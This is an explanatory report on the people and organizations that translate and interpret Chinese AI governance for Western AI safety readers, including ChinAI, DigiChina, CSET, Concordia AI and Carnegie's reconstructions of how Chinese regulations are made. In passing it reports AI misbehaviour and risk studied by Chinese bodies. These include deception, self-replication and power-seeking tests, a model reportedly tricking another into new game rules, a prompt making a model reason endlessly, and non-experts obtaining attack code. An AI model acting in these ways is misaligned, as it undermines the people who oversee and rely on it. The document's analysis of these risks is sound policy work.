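# Analysts and organizations that interpret Chinese AI governance for Western AI safety readers

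## Who explains Chinese AI governance to Western safety readers, and why they are needed

China governs artificial intelligence through a growing body of regulations, technical standards, industry pledges and Communist Party documents, nearly all of them in Chinese. A small group of translators, think-tank researchers and go-between organizations explains them to readers abroad. Some of those readers work on AI safety, especially frontier AI risk, which is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Examples include help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. These readers want to know whether officials, companies and scientists in China worry about the same dangers, and whether they are acting on those concerns.

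Few Western AI safety readers can check Chinese sources for themselves. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, noted in 2019 that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western AI news within a day or two. Very little Chinese material reaches English readers that quickly. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, the host Michael Chui remarked that many Chinese developers read English papers and help write them. Very few Western practitioners keep up with Chinese-language material, even though much of it is openly available. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assumed that most of their audience could not read Chinese easily when they updated their *China x AI Reference list*, a reading list for people interested in AI safety and policy.

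Machine translation helps, though Wagner and colleagues call it imperfect in many ways and add that the subject is hard even for people who speak Chinese and have lived in China. A newcomer with a flawless translation would still not know whether the body that issued a document can enforce it, whether a later draft dropped an interesting clause, or whether the writer of an alarming essay has any influence on officials. Most of an interpreter's work is answering questions like these.

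### The interpreters

Ding started the newsletter ChinAI in 2018, as a graduate student at Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a new research group there, had advertised for interns and preferred applicants who knew Chinese. While researching a report for GovAI, he came across a 500-page book by the internet company Tencent and a government think tank on China's AI strategy, and he began emailing translated chapters to colleagues. The emails grew into a newsletter that usually comes out weekly and is built around one full translation. Ding now teaches at George Washington University. In ChinAI, he advises anyone curious about China to "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing." The magazine ChinaFile puts the readership at more than 14,000 subscribers, including policymakers, scholars and journalists.

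ChinaTalk, founded by Jordan Schneider, also grew out of translation. Schneider has run its podcast since 2017. According to an old profile at New America, a Washington think tank, he lived in Beijing and sent out weekly translations of popular technology articles from the Chinese app WeChat. ChinaTalk now describes itself as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and writes mainly for American officials, congressional staff, executives and journalists. AI safety is only one of its subjects, along with semiconductors, industrial policy and war.

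Two university projects translate the official documents themselves. DigiChina has published translations of Chinese technology policy, with context and expert comment, since 2017. That year it produced the first complete English version of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the government's strategy up to 2030. Graham Webster co-founded the project at New America and took it to Stanford University in 2019, according to his profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He wants English-language debates about Chinese policy to rest on primary sources, and DigiChina often asks several scholars to comment on the same text. Georgetown University established the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019. CSET serves the American policy community and translates on a larger scale than DigiChina. It had translated 357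 key documents from Russia and China by its third year, and more than 500 by 2023. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, came to the job after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and write mostly for policymakers and researchers. They focus more on how a document came about than on the document itself. Sheehan's 2023 and 2024 reports trace Chinese AI regulations to the people and public controversies behind them.

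Unlike all of these, Concordia AI works from inside China. It is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that explains the Chinese and Western sides to each other and arranges contact between them. Its English publications for foreign researchers and policymakers interested in safety include a newsletter and, since 2023, the *State of AI Safety in China* reports. Brian Tse, its founder and chief executive, advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to Tse's GovAI profile. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager, has handled Concordia's work with the United Nations, the international AI safety summits and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Ng also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, according to the Oxford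 Martin AI Governance Initiative. Roles like these give Concordia access that an analyst in Washington lacks, but also relationships that it has to protect.

The last two come from outside the AI field. Trey McArver co-founded Trivium China in 2017 as an advisory firm for multinational companies and international investors. Trivium China says its analysts go through hundreds of Chinese laws, policies, articles and reports every weekday, and subscribers pay for the digest. The China Media Project began in 2004 at the University of Hong Kong and now works from the United States, with a research hub in Taipei. Its staff study Chinese media and the political language of the Communist Party, mostly for journalists and China scholars. They can therefore explain what a stock phrase means in Party usage, which AI specialists can miss.

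The group is small and its members use one another's work. Ding commented on drafts of the reference list. Of the list's compilers, Saad Siddiqui has written for ChinAI and Gabriel Wagner writes much of Concordia AI's newsletter. Helen Toner of CSET has translated for ChinAI and contributed to DigiChina. A safety reader who finds the same interpretation in three places may therefore not be seeing three independent judgements.

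### Chinese institutions and the weight of their documents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and generative AI. The technical committee TC260 drafts national standards for cybersecurity and for AI safety and security. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that wrote the 500-page book with Tencent, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also tests models. Wagner and colleagues date its evaluations of AI trustworthiness to around 2019 or 2020 and those of large language models to 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds its own models and studies the risks of advanced ones.

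The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025. Its backers present it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Those institutes had formed an international network without China, and in a February 2025 forum DigiChina described CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in international discussions. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) brings companies, officials and foreign guests to Shanghai each July. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in 2026 President Xi Jinping attended for the first time.

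Documents from these bodies differ greatly in legal force. China has binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes) and generative AI services, and the CAC led most of this work. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng explained one of their requirements, that developers enter their models in a government algorithm registry and assess the models' safety in the process. China has no comprehensive AI law, which would rank above these regulations. Two groups of scholars have written unofficial draft laws, which Western readers can easily mistake for government bills.

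A technical standard describes how to do something, such as test a model or label its output, and most AI standards in China are formally voluntary. The line between rule and standard is blurry, however, because developers carry out the compulsory self-assessment largely according to a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. The document also advised providers to watch for longer-term risks, including deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, and the first draft, in May, omitted the longer-term risks. Later in 2024 the committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that discussed frontier risks at length. Someone who had read only the February document or only the May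 draft would have misjudged the committee's position. The framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026.

In a voluntary pledge, companies make public promises that no regulator enforces. One example is the AI Security and Safety Commitments, which Ding described as industry-led in a January 2026 issue of the *ChinAI Newsletter*.

A leader's speech does not directly bind companies, but it may matter more in the long run than a minor regulation because ministries take their direction from it. The AI timeline published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, includes an April 2025 Politburo study session at which Xi called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Xi meant freedom from foreign suppliers, in response to export controls, though a safety researcher might think the phrase referred to loss of control over AI. Formal Party resolutions carry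 more authority than most speeches. In July 2024 the third plenum, a strategy-setting meeting of the Party's Central Committee, proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Ng called this one of the strongest public signals of concern at the top of the Chinese system, but noted that nobody yet knew how officials would carry it out.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, the prevention of accidents and harm, and security, protection against threats, which can include political ones. TC260 uses *anquan* in the Chinese titles of both its 2024 framework, called the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English, and the standard that grew out of its February document, which sets "basic security requirements" for generative AI services. Ding's writing and the reference list often use "safety/security", which leaves the choice open.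 Context sometimes settles which sense an author meant, but a Chinese official may well mean both, and interpreters disagree about how much of what Western readers call AI safety the word covers.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

The interpreters' findings inform a policy dispute about engagement, meaning contact with Chinese officials, companies or scientists to reduce shared AI risks. Engagement sceptics think such contact achieves little or gives Beijing an advantage. They argue that the scientists who talk about loss of control may have no say over policy, and that dialogue may slow American companies or pass on useful knowledge while Chinese companies carry on. Engagement enthusiasts think contact is promising and that people in the West underrate Chinese concern about AI risk. Tse made this case in a *Time* op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, which disputes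 a common argument in Washington that because China does not care about safety, the United States cannot either.

Neither position requires a particular view of the Chinese government, since a sceptic can accept that many Chinese scientists are sincerely worried and an enthusiast can accept that Beijing is a rival and a censor. The two sides disagree mainly about whether experts' concern changes what companies and regulators do, and about the drawbacks of contact. Both can cite Ng, who said in 2024 that Chinese regulation had so far concentrated on social stability and data security, but that regulators could extend the registry and the self-assessments to frontier risks, for instance by asking developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. By September 2026 Concordia AI was reporting that the CAC had flagged loss of control and biological risks, which shifts the debate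 to what the regulator will require.

It is harder to establish whether Chinese experts are sincere when they talk about AI safety. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the blog Logogram, concedes that some may do so partly to place themselves among the world's far-sighted technologists, but calls it quite unlikely that their statements are meant mainly to fool foreigners.

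### Four kinds of evidence

Interpreters argue from translated texts more than from anything else. In 2018, Ding devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk and proposes that AI systems include a mechanism that destroys them if they try to rewrite their own programming. The translation shows that a Chinese scholar took the subject seriously at that date, but not how influential he was. Ding had never heard of Zhao before a friend sent him the essay, and he had to ask a professor of political philosophy, who told him that Zhao was very influential.

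Reconstructions of policymaking, such as Sheehan's, also use texts, but they try to explain why a rule took the form it did by putting the texts in sequence and adding what is known about the people and institutions involved. They can provide some evidence of influence, which a single translation cannot, but the analyst has to infer the decisive conversations because they usually took place in private.

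Some interpreters use quantitative evidence. CSET's researchers can estimate how much Chinese scientists publish on a topic using its data on some 240 million scholarly documents. Concordia AI tests models directly, and reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These findings depend less on which quotations someone chooses and more on what the researchers count as safety.

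Analysts learn the rest first-hand, through visits, conferences, interviews and joint projects. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gathers observations from three people who travelled to Shanghai for the conference, on subjects from computing power to safety. A visitor can ask follow-up questions and notice which topics draw large audiences. But conference organizers choose the speakers, and foreign visitors mostly meet the Chinese participants who wanted to meet them.

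## Translated documents and annotated summaries

AI safety readers who don't read Chinese can follow a good deal of Chinese AI policy through ChinAI, DigiChina, CSET and Concordia AI. These sources differ in who picks the documents, how much of each document appears in English and who comments on it, which affects what readers conclude. Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest case for doing this translation work.

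### The language asymmetry

Ding calls the uneven flow of AI news between Chinese and English speakers a language asymmetry. On a McKinsey Global Institute podcast, Anna Bernasek compared it to a one-way mirror. Ding attributed the speed of Chinese reporting on Western AI to fierce competition among technology outlets such as Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin. Many of his early translations were of articles from these outlets.

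Ding thought the asymmetry distorted Western views of what Chinese companies could do, and in 2019 he argued that Western observers consistently overstated Chinese AI capabilities. He attributed this partly to sensational journalism and interest groups, and partly to ignorance of the technical work inside the companies. His best example was a Chinese essay by Li Guofei, a respected writer on investment, who had interviewed people at Tencent. Li found that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, and that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. According to English headlines at the time, Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, presented Ding's view as a counterpoint to talk of an AI arms race.

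The claim about capabilities is now dated. By December 2024 Ding himself was translating a Chinese evaluation whose title described Chinese open-source models as leading foreign ones and closing in on the best closed models. The claim about language has held up better. In early 2026 ChinAI #343 covered a report on AI safety and security governance by the state think tank CAICT. The report cited a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models, and Stanford's AI Index. Ding had seen the same list of vulnerabilities in an earlier Tencent report. It would be hard to find a Western government think tank that cites Chinese work on AI safety so routinely.

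Ding gives examples of the gap but has not measured it. His remedy still follows from them. By its own description, ChinAI "bets on the proposition" that the best-informed people on many of these questions are Chinese and already publish what they know in Chinese.

### The misperception spiral

Translating Chinese writers does not help much if readers assume that those writers see the United States clearly. In December 2024 Ding published ChinAI #292, "The Misperception Spiral in US-China tech policy competition", with a feature text on Chinese misperceptions of American technology strategy. In international relations, a spiral occurs when each state mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression and responds in kind, which confirms the other's fears. In technology policy, American officials might overestimate how capable and coordinated China's AI effort is, and restrict exports. Chinese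 analysts might then read the restrictions as part of a more coherent plan than Washington has, and call for self-reliance. Americans might in turn read those calls as a drive for dominance.

Ding returned to the subject in ChinAI #308, which featured a commentary by the editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review*. They contrasted a "human-centered", open-source path for AI, represented by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with an American path set by "runaway tech capital". They argued that Silicon Valley figures such as Peter Thiel play up rivalry with China to protect their own interests, and have pushed for export controls abroad and deregulation at home. Ding called some of the comparisons overly crude. He ran the piece anyway because the journal is an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals, and readers who want to understand how those intellectuals see American policy need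 the full picture, including what they get wrong.

A careless translation can directly escalate tensions. An essay published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, examined a State Department report that translated a Chinese phrase about winning the initiative, the advantage and the future. The department's English implied that initiative leads to a future of dominance. The original is a list, and its last item is "the future", not "a dominant position". The department hadn't invented anything, but its English sounded more like a plan for supremacy than the Chinese did.

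The spiral of mistaken views matters to safety readers because it could make either country less willing to slow down for the sake of caution, since each can point to the other's supposed determination to win. Translations can show that people on both sides hold mistaken views. They are weaker evidence that one side's mistakes cause the other's, because that depends on what officials read and believed when they made decisions.

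### ChinAI: a text chosen by readers

About every seven or eight issues, Ding lists recent Chinese articles under the heading "Around the Horn", and subscribers vote on which one he should translate. He then writes a short note on where the text comes from, describes what he found interesting in it, links to the translation in an open online document, and adds a few recommended links. Paying subscribers get nothing extra, and their subscriptions cover the cost for everyone else.

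The vote makes ChinAI unusual and affects what it covers. One of the nine or so candidates on the May 2026 list was about safety, and it covered the first-quarter results of a safety benchmark. The others included pieces on presentation software, DeepSeek's valuation and Chinese universities that had dropped thousands of degree programmes. The winners also reflect the interests of English-speaking readers. The *Beijing Cultural Review* commentary, which is about the United States as much as China, won by the biggest margin Ding had seen in almost 20 rounds. In the vote that produced #343, readers overwhelmingly chose the CAICT report, although Ding had hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI".

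In ChinAI #343, Jeffrey Ding told readers that a report's four authors were affiliated with CAICT, China's AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. These affiliations are more useful than a think tank's name alone because they connect the report to a regulator and the police. He also picked out a passage listing "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models, a phrase that safety readers would want to know about.

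Ding also checked some of the report's claims. The report described a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting new rules, but Ding thought the game was ordinary chess. It also warned about KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool for hackers, and Ding cited an outside analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming. The translation covered the first half of the report, a set of slides, and Ding asked for volunteers to help translate the full version.

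Working at this speed leads to mistakes, which Ding openly acknowledges. In 2025 he compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and concluded that CAICT's was shrinking. Its first version, from April 2024, tested models for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", whereas an update a year later covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He repeated the point in ChinAI #343 but withdrew it in #351, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code. For some months, his subscribers had reason to believe that a state institute was losing interest in the more serious risks. The tests he had missed only partly undercut his original conclusion, because they cover faulty code and cyber misuse rather than models that seek power.

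### DigiChina: laws, drafts and a panel of specialists

DigiChina's editors mostly respond to official events in China. When a regulator publishes a draft or the Politburo meets, they decide whether to translate the document, publish expert comments on it, or both.

Fast translation matters most while a rule can still change. The CAC released its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and DigiChina announced a translation the next day, drawing attention to new requirements on training data and on the accuracy of what models produce. Foreign companies and researchers could therefore read the whole draft while the CAC was still collecting comments. The final measures, issued that July, softened both requirements. For example, the draft required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final measures asked them only to take effective steps to improve it. Anyone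 who read only the April translation would have thought China's rules were stricter than they turned out to be.

DigiChina's older guide to the Personal Information Protection Law, China's data privacy law, links to the translations and analyses the project produced throughout the law's legislative history, up to the final text. Readers can compare the versions to see what legislators added and dropped. This is harder for AI, where several bodies issue rules and many remain in draft.

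DigiChina's expert forums are most useful for documents whose importance is unclear. In August 2023, it held one on an unofficial draft AI law by legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The forum's title, "Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law", identified the draft as an expert proposal.

That caution was justified, because Zhou Hui, who led the group, was still calling for a comprehensive law more than two years later and acknowledged that China's legal community did not agree on the need for one. According to AI Safety in China, the State Council had announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer and did not present the law as urgent. The proposal is good evidence of what one group of well-placed scholars wanted and thought a law could cover, but it does not reliably indicate what the state was about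 to do.

In May 2025 DigiChina asked eight specialists what was new, old and missing in Xi Jinping's message to a Politburo study session on AI. What was missing matters most, because a reader cannot spot an omission in a translation without knowing what usually appears. DigiChina also noted that this was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one in 2018, which gave the contributors a point of comparison. But a panel draws on the same small circle of interpreters. Contributors to this one included Toner and Paul Triolo, who reported from the Shanghai conference in 2026.

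### CSET: the full text with little comment

CSET mainly translates official documents such as plans, regulations and standards. A typical translation gives a one-paragraph summary and details of the Chinese source, the translator and the editor, followed by the complete text, with hardly any opinion added.

CSET translated both the draft of China's measures on ethics review for AI, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had put out for comment, and the trial version of April 2026. Readers can therefore compare the two clause by clause without relying on anyone's account of what changed. Chinese ministries use "trial" for rules that take effect but that they expect to revise, which needs explaining because an English speaker may think compliance is optional. The text also doesn't show whether the committees that review AI projects ever reject one, which a safety researcher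 would want to know.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory also runs AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies from several countries. Its editors warn on the page for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* that footnotes, tables and similar material may be missing, and they send readers to the original for the official text. They also mark the subject tags as provisional until a second editor has reviewed them, so a subject search that finds nothing doesn't show that the Chinese authors ignored the subject.

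It is hard to keep terms consistent across many translations. CSET maintains a glossary of Chinese technical terms, and Ding has pointed his readers to it, but a glossary cannot settle every case. When the Party's Central Committee called for systems to oversee AI in July 2024, the official English text used "safety". Concordia AI noted that the official translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so a reader who compared only the English versions might infer a change of policy when the difference could come from the translators. The choice may still be meaningful, because the Party's translators know that foreigners read their work, but readers cannot tell from the English alone.

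### Concordia AI: what happened, then what it implies

Concordia AI's newsletter consists mostly of summaries of developments that bear on AI safety, which its staff select and group under international governance, domestic governance, technical research and expert views. Most entries begin with background on the institution or person, then summarize the content and end with a separate paragraph labelled "Implications". The editors give Chinese names in both characters and Roman letters, and link to the original document and any official English version, so that readers can check the facts and judge the interpretation for themselves.

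Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* opens with a speech that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave at Davos in January 2025. The factual part of the item explains that Ding is one of China's top seven leaders and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. In the speech, he warned that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a term for a very likely but neglected threat, and said that China would not compete recklessly. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence.

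In the "Implications" paragraph, Concordia AI makes the stronger claim that the speech signalled heightened concern. It gives two reasons. Nobody had previously applied both "gray rhino" and "disorderly competition" to international AI competition. Top officials also rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, but when they had used the term about finance, it had tended to coincide with concrete government action.

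A foreign reader could not make this kind of inference alone, but it is fragile. It rests on a handful of cases from a different field, where the state already had regulators and tools for intervening. The vice premier used the phrase about competition between countries, not the behaviour of AI systems, and complaints about competition suit a government that objects to American export controls. Concordia AI conceded that the remarks were consistent with China's existing criticism of those controls. Because the facts and the inference appear in separate paragraphs, a sceptical reader can accept that the speech took place and matters without concluding that Beijing was about to act on loss of control.

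AI Safety in China also reports less encouraging signs. Issue 24, from December 2025, covers a CAICT report that sorts risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. The report gives high priority to serious, likely harms that current systems already cause. It ranks data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium because they are common but less severe. Self-awareness and loss of control in future general-purpose systems rank as "medium-low" because CAICT considers them extremely severe, but unlikely in the near term and technologically immature. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks.

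Sceptics can cite the ranking as proof that a leading state think tank puts chatbot leaks ahead of catastrophe, while enthusiasts can answer that CAICT takes loss of control seriously enough to assess it and to advise preparing for it. The scheme marks a risk down for being distant, so someone who believes that preparation must begin years in advance could accept every one of CAICT's estimates and still reject the ranking. Concordia AI's description of loss of control as acknowledged but not a leading priority is fair. Concordia AI also found the absence of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks surprising because CAICT's president had stressed them in public, a discrepancy that only someone who had followed him for some time would have noticed.

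### The same report in two newsletters

ChinAI #351 appears to cover the same CAICT report as Concordia AI's newsletter. Both newsletters date the report to November 2025 and give the same results for 15 coding models: two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Ding counted 40 pages and Concordia AI 58, so they may have worked from different versions.

Readers of Concordia AI and Ding would have come away with quite different impressions. Concordia AI listed the low ranking of loss of control among its key takeaways. Ding's takeaways do not mention it, but he said he had read about half the document when he wrote them. He focused on what the tests found and how little CAICT disclosed, since most of the results do not name the model. He also mentioned a finding by Peking University researchers that a short phrase about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason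 endlessly.

AI Safety in China gave more detail on misuse, reporting that people without expertise had obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It also noted that CAICT treats AI self-awareness as a frontier risk and illustrates it with AI agents that conversed in a non-human language. The example is weak because agents can switch to a more compact language without being aware of anything. It suggests that CAICT's thinking about frontier risk is less developed than its testing of code.

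Neither account is wrong. But the loss-of-control ranking is probably the report's most important passage for safety readers, and whether they saw it depended on which newsletter they read. The full translation that Ding linked to includes it.

### Representativeness, standing and enforcement

Readers of all four projects see selected texts and rarely learn what was left out. ChinAI's subscribers vote for what interests them. CSET favours official documents, so its archive contains less about arguments among Chinese engineers. Concordia AI looks for material on safety, so a year of its newsletters could give readers the impression that safety dominates official discussion in Beijing. Its editors sometimes correct for this. For example, their account of China's annual legislative session in March 2025 noted that the government's main work report did not address AI safety. Concordia AI's counts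 of published safety papers also help, though they cover research and not policy.

Readers of a translation also need to know the author's standing, because an obscure professor and a trusted adviser may write the same sentence. In November 2025, an expert group at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, proposed international measures against AI risks that could threaten human survival, including suspending dangerous experiments. Someone who read only the proposal could take it for something close to the regulator's own position. AI Safety in China thought the proposal might influence the CAC, but it had also read the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions. Safety readers would be unlikely to request translations of these accounts, which barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. AI Safety in China concluded from them that experts, not political leaders,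 were still driving the discussion at the conference.

Enforcement is even harder to judge from a text. In *The Hurdle to Greater U.S.-China Understanding*, yiqinfu (2022) wrote that the skills needed to explain Chinese law to Americans include knowledge of both languages, both countries' legal jargon, and years of experience of Chinese political culture. That experience helps an interpreter gauge how strictly officials will apply a law. The essay named Jeremy Daum and Changhao Wei as two of the handful of people with all these skills. Contact with companies can supply some of the missing information. After visiting Shanghai in 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Accurate translations of a regulation and a company's safety pledge might not reveal this.

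### Activity in 2026 and the effect of machine translation

ChinAI remains the most regular of the four. Ding calls it "(sometimes) weekly", and he published an issue every Monday from 20 April to 11 May 2026. CSET was still translating new rules that spring, including the ethics measures. Concordia AI said in 2025 that it would return to monthly publication, but its next five issues took about eight months. It was still reporting on Chinese policy in September 2026.

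DigiChina has slowed down. Its newsletter page listed six items for 2023, two for 2024 and two for 2025 up to November. In June 2026, the most recent dated item on its home page was a December 2025 study of China's open-weight models. The archive is still as useful as before, but readers can no longer count on finding an English translation of a new Chinese draft there the day after its release.

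There is little direct evidence of how machine translation has affected these projects, but it has clearly made a rough English version of a new regulation easy to get, which weakens the case for waiting for a human one. It has not replaced the work around the text, such as finding the document, identifying its authors, spotting a mistake about chess or remembering what a think tank's president said last year. ChinAI #343 already reflects this, with a page of commentary followed by half a translation. Precise wording still matters for laws and for words such as *anquan*, where a fluent machine translation hides the choice of meaning.

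More translation may not improve judgement. *Lost in translation*, an essay on the political science blog The Loop, points out that Western foreign ministries employ far more Chinese speakers than they once did. But governments were slow to grasp China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, which Chinese sources had signalled long before.

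## Reconstructing how Chinese AI policy is made

A translation shows what a rule requires but rarely why. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what an app shows each user, are mostly about online content. But Article 20 requires companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose shifts an algorithm assigns, an unexpected concern for an internet censor. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) proposed a way to explain such clauses, which he calls reverse engineering. He applied it in detail in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024).

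### Working backwards from a finished rule

Sheehan starts with a regulation China has already adopted, breaks it into terms, concepts and requirements, and looks for the origin of each. Unusual terms are the easiest to trace. "Algorithmic recommendation" rarely appeared in Chinese state media before late 2016, so he could find the articles that turned it into a political issue and read the complaints in them. He treats the number of mentions in state newspapers as a rough proxy for the Party's interest. To trace a requirement, he looks for people who had asked for something similar earlier, and he has sometimes talked to advisers who worked on the draft.

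Some of Sheehan's evidence is easy to overlook. An industry alliance had posted on its website a slide deck about one committee's first year. He could tell from screenshots in the CAC's user manual for its algorithm registry that the regulator collects far more about each algorithm than it publishes. A draft regulation doesn't name the CAC bureau that wrote it, so he infers the author from the bureau it names to receive comments.

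Sheehan sorts the influences into four layers, which he calls a policy funnel. Real-world conditions, such as a new technology or a weak economy, create a demand for policy and limit the options. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology shape what officials see as a problem. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. Finally, ministries and Party bodies write the rule. He warns that the process is often ad hoc and that proposals move back and forth between the layers.

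The model's second layer is probably its most contested. Many foreign observers assume that Xi decides everything important, and Sheehan agrees that he has micromanaged some issues, such as the crackdown on private tutoring. But Sheehan found no sign that Xi had micromanaged AI regulation up to 2023. State media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, as they often do with other policies, and the rules lacked the uncompromising approach to trade-offs that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. This is a reasonable argument, though it is an argument from silence, and Sheehan limited it to the period he had studied. He thought Xi set the overall direction and that nobody would contradict his explicit wishes.

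The funnel works better as a checklist than as a theory. Sheehan lets the order and weight of the layers vary by issue, so almost any regulation's history would fit it. He wanted it to help predict new rules as well as explain old ones, but to make predictions, an analyst would need to know which layer matters most when they conflict.

### One regulation, traced to its sources

China's rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of the Party's objections to a news app, Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app matched readers with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, argued in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on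 three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan concludes that the Party mainly worried about losing control over which stories people see, since it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story and algorithms were now making that choice.

Work on a broader policy followed the punishment of one company. In early 2019 the CAC asked the AI Industry Alliance, which the state think tank CAICT leads in practice, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, wrote a voluntary pledge, and drafted technical requirements for news recommendation. In December 2019 the CAC issued broader content rules that touched on recommendation systems. A year later the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a long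 list of legal problems to address by 2025. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had got both issues onto the leadership's agenda and made itself the obvious regulator for them.

The CAC published a draft in August 2021 and the final rules that December. Most of the drafting happened in private, but Sheehan could describe the usual sequence. A bureau consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred of them, and may ask a few to write passages. The text then goes to other CAC bureaus, other ministries, the public and the ministries again. A clause against monopolistic uses of algorithms appeared only in the final version. Sheehan infers that the market regulator, which co-signed that version, asked for it.

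The push for Article 20, which protects workers, came from outside the bureaucracy. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, drawing on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists, into food delivery riders who ran red lights and died trying to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The article went viral, state media joined in, and in July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft followed a month later and included protections for workers. Advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry prompted these provisions. Sheehan introduces Article 20 as one of the changes made after the draft, but in his own chronology the draft already contained such protections.

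This testimony makes the delivery riders Sheehan's strongest example. Without it, he would have only a plausible sequence of events, in which an article appeared, people got angry and a rule followed. He has little more than such a sequence for the companion regulation on "deep synthesis". Tencent's research institute promoted the term in a May 2020 report as a less alarming alternative to "deepfakes". The term had never appeared in state media before the report, and in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of a draft. Sheehan calls its route into the draft a mystery. He also suspects the report partly backfired, because Tencent had stretched the term to cover many harmless uses of AI and the regulators adopted the wide definition too.

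Sheehan also leaves open where the idea for the algorithm registry came from. Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, had called for one in 2016, and another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies during the CAC's consultations. Sheehan's account of what happened to the registry afterwards is more useful to safety readers. The generative AI rules of July 2023 did not formally change the registration process, but regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. This turned a filing system into something close to a licence, a change that readers could not have learned about from a translation of the rules.

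### From finished rules to frontier risk

In these studies, Sheehan knew the outcome and looked for its causes. From August 2024, he and his colleagues at Carnegie also followed a debate about frontier AI risk and tried to judge whether the people in it were influencing China's leadership. This was harder because the debate had not yet produced a binding rule.

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) begins with the scientists. Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that a self-improving general AI would end in catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. Sheehan thought their views mattered because Chinese officials consult senior academics more than American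 officials do. Some official language had also moved closer to the scientists' views. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included the same demand in October 2023.

The scientists disagreed about urgency, however. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift towards safety immediately. Sheehan also declined to read much into China's signature on the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, since Beijing had good reason to want to be included in international discussions whatever it thought of the risks.

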